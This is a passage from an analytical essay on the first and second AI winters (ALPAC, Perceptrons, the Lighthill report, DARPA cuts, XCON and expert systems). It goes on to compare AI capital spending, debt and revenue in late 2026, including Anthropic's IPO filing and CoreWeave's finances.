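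The last of these was a government service that used freelance specialists. It charged by the English word, while the air force counted Russian words, so the real price difference was somewhat smaller. But the figure for machine translation leaves out the cost of the computer.

Machine translation was poor, and it also had to compete with human translators who were good, plentiful and cheap. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. ALPAC wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need.

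The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the roughly $2 million a year that had gone to machine translation. Pierce supplied the figure because other scientists feared that the report, read alone, might end support for the whole subject.

In a news story for *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that the ALPAC committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. The translation company Pangeanic notes that some groups carried on, notably at Wayne State University. Funding may also have started to fall before the report came out. Air Force spending on machine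 translation fell from $2.0 million in the 1964 fiscal year to $0.7 million in 1965, although it had also swung widely in earlier years.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt's Navy-funded university laboratory in the US developed the perceptron, a single-layer network, in the 1950s. Rosenblatt predicted that it might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out mathematically what such a network could compute.

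Suppose a unit with two inputs switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. The simplest limit is that it can't switch on when exactly one input is on and stay off otherwise. It has to stay off when both inputs are off, so t must be at least 0. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on.

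Minsky and Papert's main results concerned larger perceptrons, in which a layer of fixed detectors examines parts of an image and a single trainable unit adds up their weighted outputs. Such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the entire image. To determine whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows. Adding more small detectors or training longer doesn't remove these requirements.

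These proofs don't apply to networks with trainable hidden layers. A network with two hidden units can solve the two-input problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, the other switches on if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the hidden units. Minsky and Papert suspected, but didn't claim to have proved, that extending their analysis to more layers would lead nowhere. Back-propagation later showed that they had been much too pessimistic.

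Neural network research was hard to fund in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the effect of *Perceptrons* on budgets is harder to trace than ALPAC's because it was not a review for a funder. *Perceptrons* also favoured a rival method within AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which were the main work of Minsky's own laboratory, so a loss for neural networks was not necessarily a loss for AI as a whole.

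### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council paid for most academic AI in Britain, and by 1972 it was receiving more and more applications. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then gave what he called a highly personal view in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, which he labelled "building robots", also included general problem-solving programs and was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research, and hardly any in building robots.

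In 1972, some scientists still wrote to Lighthill that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. But the best chess programs played only as well as an English county club player, and robots needed a lot of computer time to tell simple objects apart. Programs did well only when their developers had put in detailed human knowledge of the problem. Ordinary engineering was doing better. Regulators had accepted that an automatic landing system built with classical control methods would fail less than once in ten million landings.

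Lighthill thought researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as a problem gets larger. A program with n choices at each of r steps has nʳ possible paths to search. With ten choices at each step, three steps give 1,000 paths and twenty steps give 10²⁰. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need about three million years for the twenty-step problem. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time.

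Programmers dealt with this using heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising choices. If heuristics leave two choices out of ten at each step, twenty steps give about a million paths, which take one second to search. Sixty steps would still take about 37,000 years. Heuristics therefore make larger problems manageable, but the number of paths still grows exponentially unless the heuristics leave almost no choice at each step.

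### Replies to Lighthill

The council published four comments along with Lighthill's survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Lighthill had objected that the intelligence in a heuristic program came from its programmer. Sutherland replied that the purpose of the research was to work out how to express and use such knowledge. He wanted the B in Lighthill's category B to stand for "basic", and he expected the other two categories to run short of ideas and trained people without it. But he thought most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million.

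Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill listed the leading Americans among his sources but had only read their work, not consulted them. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds. He hoped for a similar theory of intelligence, though he admitted that it was still primitive.

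The other two commentators mostly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value was in making psychologists state their theories precisely enough to run on a computer. Roger Needham of Cambridge called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. But he thought it would be as disastrous to conclude that AI should get no support as to give it privileged access to money. John McCarthy of Stanford observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

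Lighthill proposed no budget. A later introduction to the published Lighthill papers describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and the council. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. The next major British programme grew out of a review meeting in 1982.

That introduction describes the commission as a request for an unbiased view, but Haigh writes that the council hired Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, the report is better evidence of what officials wanted to do than of what changed their minds. Its technical criticisms were still largely fair for 1972, but some of its forecasts were wrong. For instance, Lighthill thought recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, and a small neural network can now do it.

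### Defence money and the speech programme

The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Haigh writes that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and that the agency didn't require a formal competition or specific results. Researchers had made big but general promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years.

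Congress then restricted defence money to work with a direct military purpose, mainly because of the Vietnam War. Legislators feared that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Accounts of the period usually cite the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, while Haigh cites a law passed in 1973. The National Science Foundation took over more of the basic research, and DARPA began to attach more conditions to its grants.

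Congress made this change without any review of AI's results, and it applied to physics as well as robotics. But disappointment with AI probably affected how DARPA carried it out. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled talk at the agency of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year, to almost nothing. He blamed his colleagues for promising more in each new proposal.

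The best-known cut was to Speech Understanding Research, a five-year DARPA programme that began in 1971. Its official aim was to recognise speech with a limited vocabulary in nearly real time, but the agency hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. At the final demonstrations in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the official aim, largely because its developers had built in information about which sentences a speaker might say.

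Restricting which sentences are allowed greatly limits the combinatorial explosion. If any of 1,000 words can come next, there are 10¹⁵ possible five-word sentences, compared with 100,000 if a fixed grammar allows only ten words at each point. But the system then can't recognize a command that a pilot phrases differently.

DARPA's speech research programme seems to have run its course, after which the agency chose not to continue it. A popular account says that DARPA felt cheated and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but that is hard to reconcile with demonstrations in 1976. Speech research survived, and commercial products later used methods that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had developed, including statistical models of how one sound follows another.

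### Haigh's case against the first winter

Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered but denies that the field as a whole did. His main evidence is that membership in SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. It had roughly doubled over the previous four years, so annual growth rose from about 19% to about 23% in what should have been the worst years. The whole association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

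Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

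Haigh also has a good explanation for why the story of a winter caught on. The researchers who lost easy funding worked at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and they and their graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynotes. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, he contrasts the 1970s with the much longer slump after the 1980s boom.

This is strong evidence about interest in AI but weak evidence about funding. Joining an interest group costs very little, and many members probably worked on something else. The book mentions include those by AI's critics. Haigh gives no totals for research spending, which can fall while membership rises. Suppose three laboratories receive 60% of a field's money and employ 10% of its researchers. If a funder halves their grants, the field loses 30% of its money, but the cut doesn't affect the other 90% of researchers.

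Measured interest in AI kept rising through the 1970s, so the decade doesn't count as a winter for the field as a whole. American machine translation did have a winter from 1966, and British AI had one from 1973. The leading American laboratories had what TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, calls a "frost".

### Technology, funders and politics

Technical limits best explain the end of funding for machine translation. The systems had failed at the task their sponsors were paying for, and the committee had measurements to prove it, although cheap human translators also made the decision much easier. In Britain the technical criticism was serious, but a dispute over one laboratory seems to have prompted the review. The new American defence rules were political in origin, and Congress would probably have passed them even if the robots had all worked.

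The cuts were deeper because the field had so few funders. The three American agencies had set up a joint group to coordinate their spending on machine translation, so one report reached all of them at once. British researchers turned down by the Science Research Council had few other places to apply. Haigh adds that early AI had produced almost nothing with obvious commercial value, so companies had little reason to replace the missing public money.

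The first AI winter only partly supports the argument for a third. The 1970s show that funders can cut research after a disappointment, even when their own advisers recommend supporting it. They also show that researchers can lose money for unrelated reasons, and that a field can keep growing while its most famous laboratories struggle.

### Laboratory programs and distribution shift

The programs of the 1960s worked in the laboratory and failed outside it, in most cases for reasons other than distribution shift, although the pattern looks similar. A search program defeated by the combinatorial explosion would find the right answer given enough time, and it fails on larger problems even if nothing else about them has changed. A neural network given unfamiliar images answers as quickly as before, but wrongly, and running it longer doesn't help. A perceptron that has to decide whether the number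 of dots is odd fails even on its training examples.

Machine translation is the closest match to deep learning's dependence on stable data. The 1954 program translated sentences its developers had chosen, while later programs had to translate whatever Soviet scientists wrote. Hospitals have similarly bought software based on tests done elsewhere. But the translation program's rules were written by people rather than learned from examples, and they could not determine whether a biologist who wrote "luk" meant an onion or a bow. More varied text alone would not have fixed this, because the program could not learn from it. A modern network can learn from the surrounding words that "luk" in a list with wheat, peas and carrots probably means onion.

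## The historical record of the second AI winter

The second AI winter followed a boom in expert systems, which rely on hand-written rules. The best known, XCON, worked well for years at a large computer manufacturer, but the company had to keep rewriting the rules as its products changed. XCON is therefore a closer precedent than anything from the 1970s for the worry about deep learning in a changing world.

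### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them, which is called the inference engine. The engine compares the rules with a list of facts about the case, applies a rule whose conditions all hold, updates the list, and repeats until no rule fits. Three simplified rules for checking a computer order might be:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
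2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place yet and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

If a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that other parts already fill, only rule 1 applies at first. Once the engine has added a controller, rule 3 applies and the engine adds a new cabinet, so rule 2 then applies. After that no rule applies, and the engine stops.

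The inference engine of an expert system that diagnoses disk drive faults contains no knowledge of disk drives, so it could also diagnose infections if someone gave it medical rules. In his Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh describes how researchers at Stanford removed the rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and offered the remaining engine to people in other fields. Companies later sold engines without rules under the name "shells".

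"Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules from their answers and went back to them whenever the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the boom's most effective promoter, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a good professional.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers, so almost every order was different. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to automate this job and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later defended the field on the 1984 panel, then wrote XCON, originally called R1, to do it.

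A typical system had about 90 components, chosen from a catalogue of 420. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, configuring one took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each. A program that tried every combination would have about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁷ paths to search, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. XCON did almost no searching, because its rules contained enough knowledge to pick the right option at each step. One of its rules checks eight conditions before the program looks for panel space for a device that connects terminals.

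In late 1979 DEC had XCON configure 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so at least 38 of the 50 configurations were right. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had reportedly processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

It is less clear how much money this saved. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts give $25 million a year for XCON alone, or $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM also reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the upkeep came to about $6 million, which is a small part of the largest estimate but nearly all of the smallest.

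### Rules that kept changing

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

When the prototype was ready, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The number of rules tripled in the next five months, because unusual orders took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The total eventually far exceeded Feigenbaum's few hundred. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 12 every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language to make maintenance easier.

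Some of the changes were presumably corrections, but DEC also kept releasing new products. If it launched a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 above would add an unnecessary controller to every order for that drive until someone wrote an exception. That person would also have to check any other rule that mentioned controllers, such as one for choosing the power supply. With 750 rules, there are about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs never did interact, because McDermott had grouped the rules by task, but the number of possible interactions helps explain why the work got harder.

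Stephen Polit, who described this work from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The DEC engineers who took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC then set up a fourteen-week course for future maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. DEC was better prepared than most companies because it had supplied computers to AI laboratories throughout the 1970s.

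### Rewriting and retraining

XCON's rules fitted DEC's catalogue at a particular date, much as a neural network's weights fit its training data, and both kinds of system become less accurate when conditions change. People in the field understood this at the time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained that the developers of Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, could write its knowledge directly into the program because that knowledge was fairly static. DEC's product range changed more often.

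Developers of an expert system have to find every rule that a new product affects, but developers who retrain a neural network don't, because the training program adjusts all the weights at once. If XCON had been a neural network, DEC might have replaced thousands of manual changes a year with a few training runs.

But retraining requires examples, and when DEC launched a new disk drive, no past order would have included it. An engineer could write a rule for the drive from its specification before the launch, then read the rule to see which orders it covered. Retraining can also change a network's answers to orders that don't involve the new drive. A language model that looks up the product manual avoids some of these problems, if someone keeps the manual correct.

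A bigger commercial difference is that the developer of a general language model can retrain it once and spread the cost over millions of customers. DEC had to pay the full cost of maintaining XCON's rules because they were about its own products, and every other company with an expert system needed its own specialists. The parallel with XCON is closer for products that need separate work in each place, such as Waymo's maps or Epic's locally tuned sepsis model.

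### The boom

XCON's success helped set off a rush to start expert-systems companies. Peter Hart, a researcher who founded one in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear about every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. In 1988, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, still presented IBM, Toyota and the British National Health Service as examples.

Governments also funded AI. In 1981 Japan set aside about $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with a £350 million programme called Alvey. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and by 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

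The best-known figure for private spending on AI is about $1 billion in 1985. Senator (2026) repeats it in *Implications for AI Research* without giving a source. Popular accounts add that most of the money went to companies' own AI departments. If so, the specialist firms sold much less than $1 billion worth of products, and the total depends heavily on which employees companies counted as working on AI.

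Claims about individual systems are also hard to check. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a 1984 conference where a man from United Airlines said a system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed he had misspoken, but others in the room believed him. Meanwhile, Teknowledge, a leading start-up, was showing customers a much less impressive program that used about 40 rules to recommend a wine.

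### Why customers lost interest

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Senator adds that they had no common sense, handled uncertain information badly and couldn't learn, although the world they described kept changing. They also tended to automate only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed patients perfectly would have saved doctors little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things.

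Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM puts more weight on the shortage of skilled people. Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce and expensive experts, but then had to hire specialists who were also scarce and expensive to maintain the systems. The shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up wages. Polit's account supports this, since groups within DEC were competing for the same few people.

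Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups with university connections sold both over roughly the same period. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Customers could fill a new database with records they already had, but buyers of an empty expert-system shell still had to pay for the most expensive part, which was drawing out people's knowledge and writing it as rules.

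Four prominent expert-systems firms survived the events of 1987 by at least a decade, longer than the usual story of a collapse suggests. The British company Logica bought Carnegie Group, McDermott's firm, in 1998, and Inference Corporation was acquired in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019. These dates don't show how well the firms were doing, and the surviving companies that sold expert-system shells had to shrink and look for new markets.

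### Lisp machines

Most AI researchers in the United States wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Several companies, including the MIT spin-offs Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. The machines also came with excellent programming tools.

By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo had become powerful enough to compete with Lisp machines, and other firms sold versions of Lisp that ran on them. The makers of general-purpose machines had a big cost advantage because they could spread design costs over many more customers. For example, if a new processor costs $20 million to design, that adds $10,000 to the price of each machine for a company that sells 2,000, but only $200 for a company that sells 100,000. A specialised machine has to be much faster to be worth the extra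 money, and it has to stay faster as its rivals improve.

Popular histories describe a half-billion-dollar industry that disappeared within a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with Senator's remark that Lisp machines sold in small quantities, mainly to research laboratories (unlike today's AI chips). Most commercial Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s.

This collapse is weak evidence that AI had disappointed anyone, because a laboratory could replace its Symbolics machine with a cheaper Sun workstation and continue the same research. But investors in Symbolics lost money and may have been reluctant to back another AI company.

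### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

DARPA's programme was more important for research. Its planners had assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. One of their tests was a self-driving military vehicle. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the vehicle, which was the first event in the worst case that Drew McDermott had described to the 1984 panel.

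Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts to AI funding. He thought the agency should back only the technologies with the best immediate prospects. DARPA shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing, which uses very fast machines for numerical work. Haigh also mentions general budget cuts under President Reagan as a cause.

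It is hard to tell how much the cuts were due to the director's taste rather than the technology. A different director might have kept more of the programme, and some of the work DARPA supported turned out to be valuable, including the Navlab vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, which contributed to later self-driving cars, and a planning system that the military used successfully in the 1991 Gulf War. But Schwartz was also reacting to a programme that was not delivering most of its promised military applications.

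The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without meeting its main goals. That was about five years after the American cuts, so its end can't have caused them, but it may have prolonged the winter. Fear of Japan had been one of the best arguments for public spending on AI, and that argument became less convincing as the project struggled.

### How deep the winter was

The second AI winter shows most clearly in attendance at AI conferences. According to *Between the Booms*, combined attendance fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The decline probably exaggerates the loss of researchers. By 1984 the main American conference had started to feel like a trade show, so many of those who stopped coming were probably salespeople and corporate visitors.

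Google's collection of digitised books has a similar pattern. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became much more common in the 1980s and then much less so in the 1990s. By 2010 it appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. "Expert systems", which had been about as common in the late 1980s, declined even faster.

Another measure is the number of papers at a conference, founded in 1989, that accepted only papers about AI systems in use. Senator counts 30 in the first year, 22 in the second, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. If the number of papers followed the number of new systems, companies were still putting AI to work in the middle of the winter, but at little more than half the earlier rate. The count is only a rough guide, because a committee chose the papers, and a company that had stopped calling its software AI had no reason to submit one.

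None of these series measures money. *Between the Booms* says that grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but it doesn't estimate the total fall in research spending. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that large numbers of established professors left for other subjects. The 1991 American model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten areas that all computer science students should study.

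Even so, this was much more of a winter than the 1970s had been. Measured interest in AI fell for more than ten years after 1986, and companies and DARPA both cut their spending. But in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter was not worldwide.

### Work that continued under other names

Phillips (1999) titled her MIT thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s *If It Works, It's Not AI*, and a lot of useful work did lose the AI label. Companies in the 1990s sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and rules became central to network security. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. NASA's CLIPS, a rule engine from the mid-1980s, ran on ordinary desktop computers. XCON's task, product configuration, became its own field of software, and researchers still held a workshop on it in 2020.

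Statistical methods did even better. In the 1970s a group at IBM had begun to treat speech recognition as a matter of probability, in a project the company never classified as AI. They estimated from a large body of text which word was likely to follow another. Machine-readable text was so scarce that their best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 their program could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. Statistical methods had become standard in language processing by about 1992, and by the end of the decade people could dictate to a home computer.

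In 1988, Judea Pearl published his book on reasoning with probabilities using Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly each belief should depend on others. Within a few years, leading researchers from rival camps had adopted a probabilistic approach.

Neural networks had almost vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, so the decline of expert systems did little to harm research on them. The paper that made back-propagation famous appeared in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. Bell Labs then trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used its technology. Most of this research took place outside the leading AI laboratories, in engineering or psychology departments and later in Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. A neural network conference that started in 1987 eventually became much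 larger than the main American AI conference.

The cheap computers that ruined the Lisp-machine companies helped these researchers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits these computers with making it possible to run networks with many layers. The work that led to AlexNet was under way in 1995, so the state of the expert-systems industry that year was a poor guide to AI's prospects.

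### Which cause did most

Cheaper hardware explains why the Lisp-machine companies failed, but not the wider decline. Falling computer prices should have made expert systems more attractive, and the database companies grew rich selling software for the same general-purpose machines.

DARPA's change of priorities did the most direct damage to American research budgets. But it came after conference attendance had peaked, and it doesn't explain why private companies gave up on the technology. They were spending their own money and did not have to follow the agency's views.

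As for the technology, the cost of keeping expert systems up to date probably did more harm than outright errors. XCON was accurate, and DEC kept it running for years despite having to change half its rules annually. DEC could do this because it configured thousands of expensive computers a year and had unusually close ties to a leading AI laboratory. A company with a smaller problem would have faced the same kind of upkeep for a much smaller return. If DEC's true savings were near the lowest estimate, XCON, the boom's most famous success, barely paid for its maintenance.

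## Spending, revenue and the market fall of late 2026

Nobody outside DEC could check how much XCON saved. Most of the companies paying for today's AI publish accounts, so their spending is much easier to measure, but few report separately what they earn from AI.

### Capital expenditure and cash

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to a count of company filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Most of this capital expenditure goes on data centres and the chips inside them. It exceeded the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs, by $31.8 billion, or about 16%. Only Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its spending.

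Profits can still look healthy because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. A company that pays $10 billion for chips spends the cash at once, but if it expects them to last five years, its reported profit falls by only $2 billion a year. If the chips turn out to be obsolete after three years, the profits it reported earlier were too high.

The spending is still rising. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' own plans for 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

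The credit-rating agency Moody's looked at PYMNTS's five companies plus CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. According to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026), Moody's expects the six to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. They generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June. If that figure didn't grow, they would have to find at least $156 billion elsewhere in 2026 and $356 billion in 2027. Moody's thinks most of them can afford to borrow more.

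### Revenue from AI

Microsoft and Amazon are the only hyperscalers that disclose their AI revenue. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), an opinion article, puts their combined total at $60 billion to $70 billion a year, compared with about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.

Anthropic has the most detailed public accounts of the developers because it filed a prospectus for a stock-market flotation in October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled, so growth clearly slowed.

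The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which is mostly an accounting effect. Some investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares. Those notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to such changes. The operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. Computing cost 55% of revenue in the first half, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

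Anthropic's future bills are more worrying. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing power and can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes $441 billion regardless of demand. The New York Times, which included deals that depend on future conditions, counted up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Spread evenly, that would be about $81 billion a year, more than the $67 billion annual rate of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to meet its commitments. It also gets about a quarter of its revenue from five customers.

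OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and large operating losses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. It has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If that means the end of 2030, the average is more than $180 billion a year.

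### A payback calculation

To estimate how much AI would have to earn to pay for one year of this spending, suppose the six companies in Moody's group spend $800 billion in 2026, all of it on AI, and every chip is put to use immediately. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. That makes $640 billion for equipment and $160 billion for buildings that might last twenty years.

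The Business Times article estimates that a chip may pay its way for only two to five years, because newer ones are so much better. If investors want a return of 10% a year, an asset that costs C and lasts n years has to bring in

0.1 × C / (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ)

every year after running costs. With a four-year life the equipment has to bring in $202 billion, and the buildings add $19 billion, for a total of $221 billion.

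Revenue must also cover running costs. CoreWeave's third-quarter results, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026), show an adjusted margin of 62% before interest, tax and depreciation. At a 60% margin, the required revenue is about $368 billion a year ($221 billion ÷ 0.6).

| Life of the chips | Revenue needed per year at a 60% margin | At a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
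| 2 years | $646 billion | $969 billion |
| 4 years | $368 billion | $552 billion |
| 5 years | $313 billion | $469 billion |

Amazon and Microsoft account for about half of the spending. If chips last four years and the margin is 60%, the two companies together would need about $184 billion a year in revenue. They have $60 billion to $70 billion. At 70% annual growth, they would reach the required level in about two years, but half the chips' life would be over by then. Each later year's purchases would require additional revenue, so four years of spending at $800 billion a year would require about $1.5 trillion a year.

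This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because not all the spending is for AI that customers buy directly. Meta, for example, can use its chips to choose which advertisements people see, and the extra income counts as advertising revenue. In another respect it is too generous, because companies earn nothing from chips until the building and power supply are ready. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that his company might end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

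Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales to those of the cloud companies would also count some money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic pays 55 cents of it to a cloud company for computing, their combined sales are $1.55, but only one dollar has come from outside the industry.

On these assumptions, spending is nearly three times revenue at the two companies that disclose enough to compare the two. Growth could close this gap, since Anthropic's revenue rose more than tenfold in a year. But the growth has to happen quickly, and the revenue required depends heavily on how long the chips last, which nobody will know for several years.

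### Debt and suppliers who finance their customers

Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Goldman Sachs later put the 2026 total so far at $296 billion and expected $440 billion in 2027.

Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. Moody's estimates that the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out. About $1 trillion of those commitments is for data-centre leases that haven't started yet. Leases are easy to overlook because the company borrows nothing, but it has to pay the rent even if the building is empty.

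CoreWeave has much less room for error than a company like Microsoft. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and about $47 billion three months later. In the third quarter, its operating income of $207 million covered about a quarter of its net interest expense of $846 million. It expects interest expense of about $1.1 billion in the fourth quarter. But its revenue had grown by 168% in a year, and customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion for future computing. To pay its debts, CoreWeave depends largely on those customers being able to honor their contracts.

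Some customers depend on their suppliers for money. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which uses its chips, and guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a data-centre site for OpenAI. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

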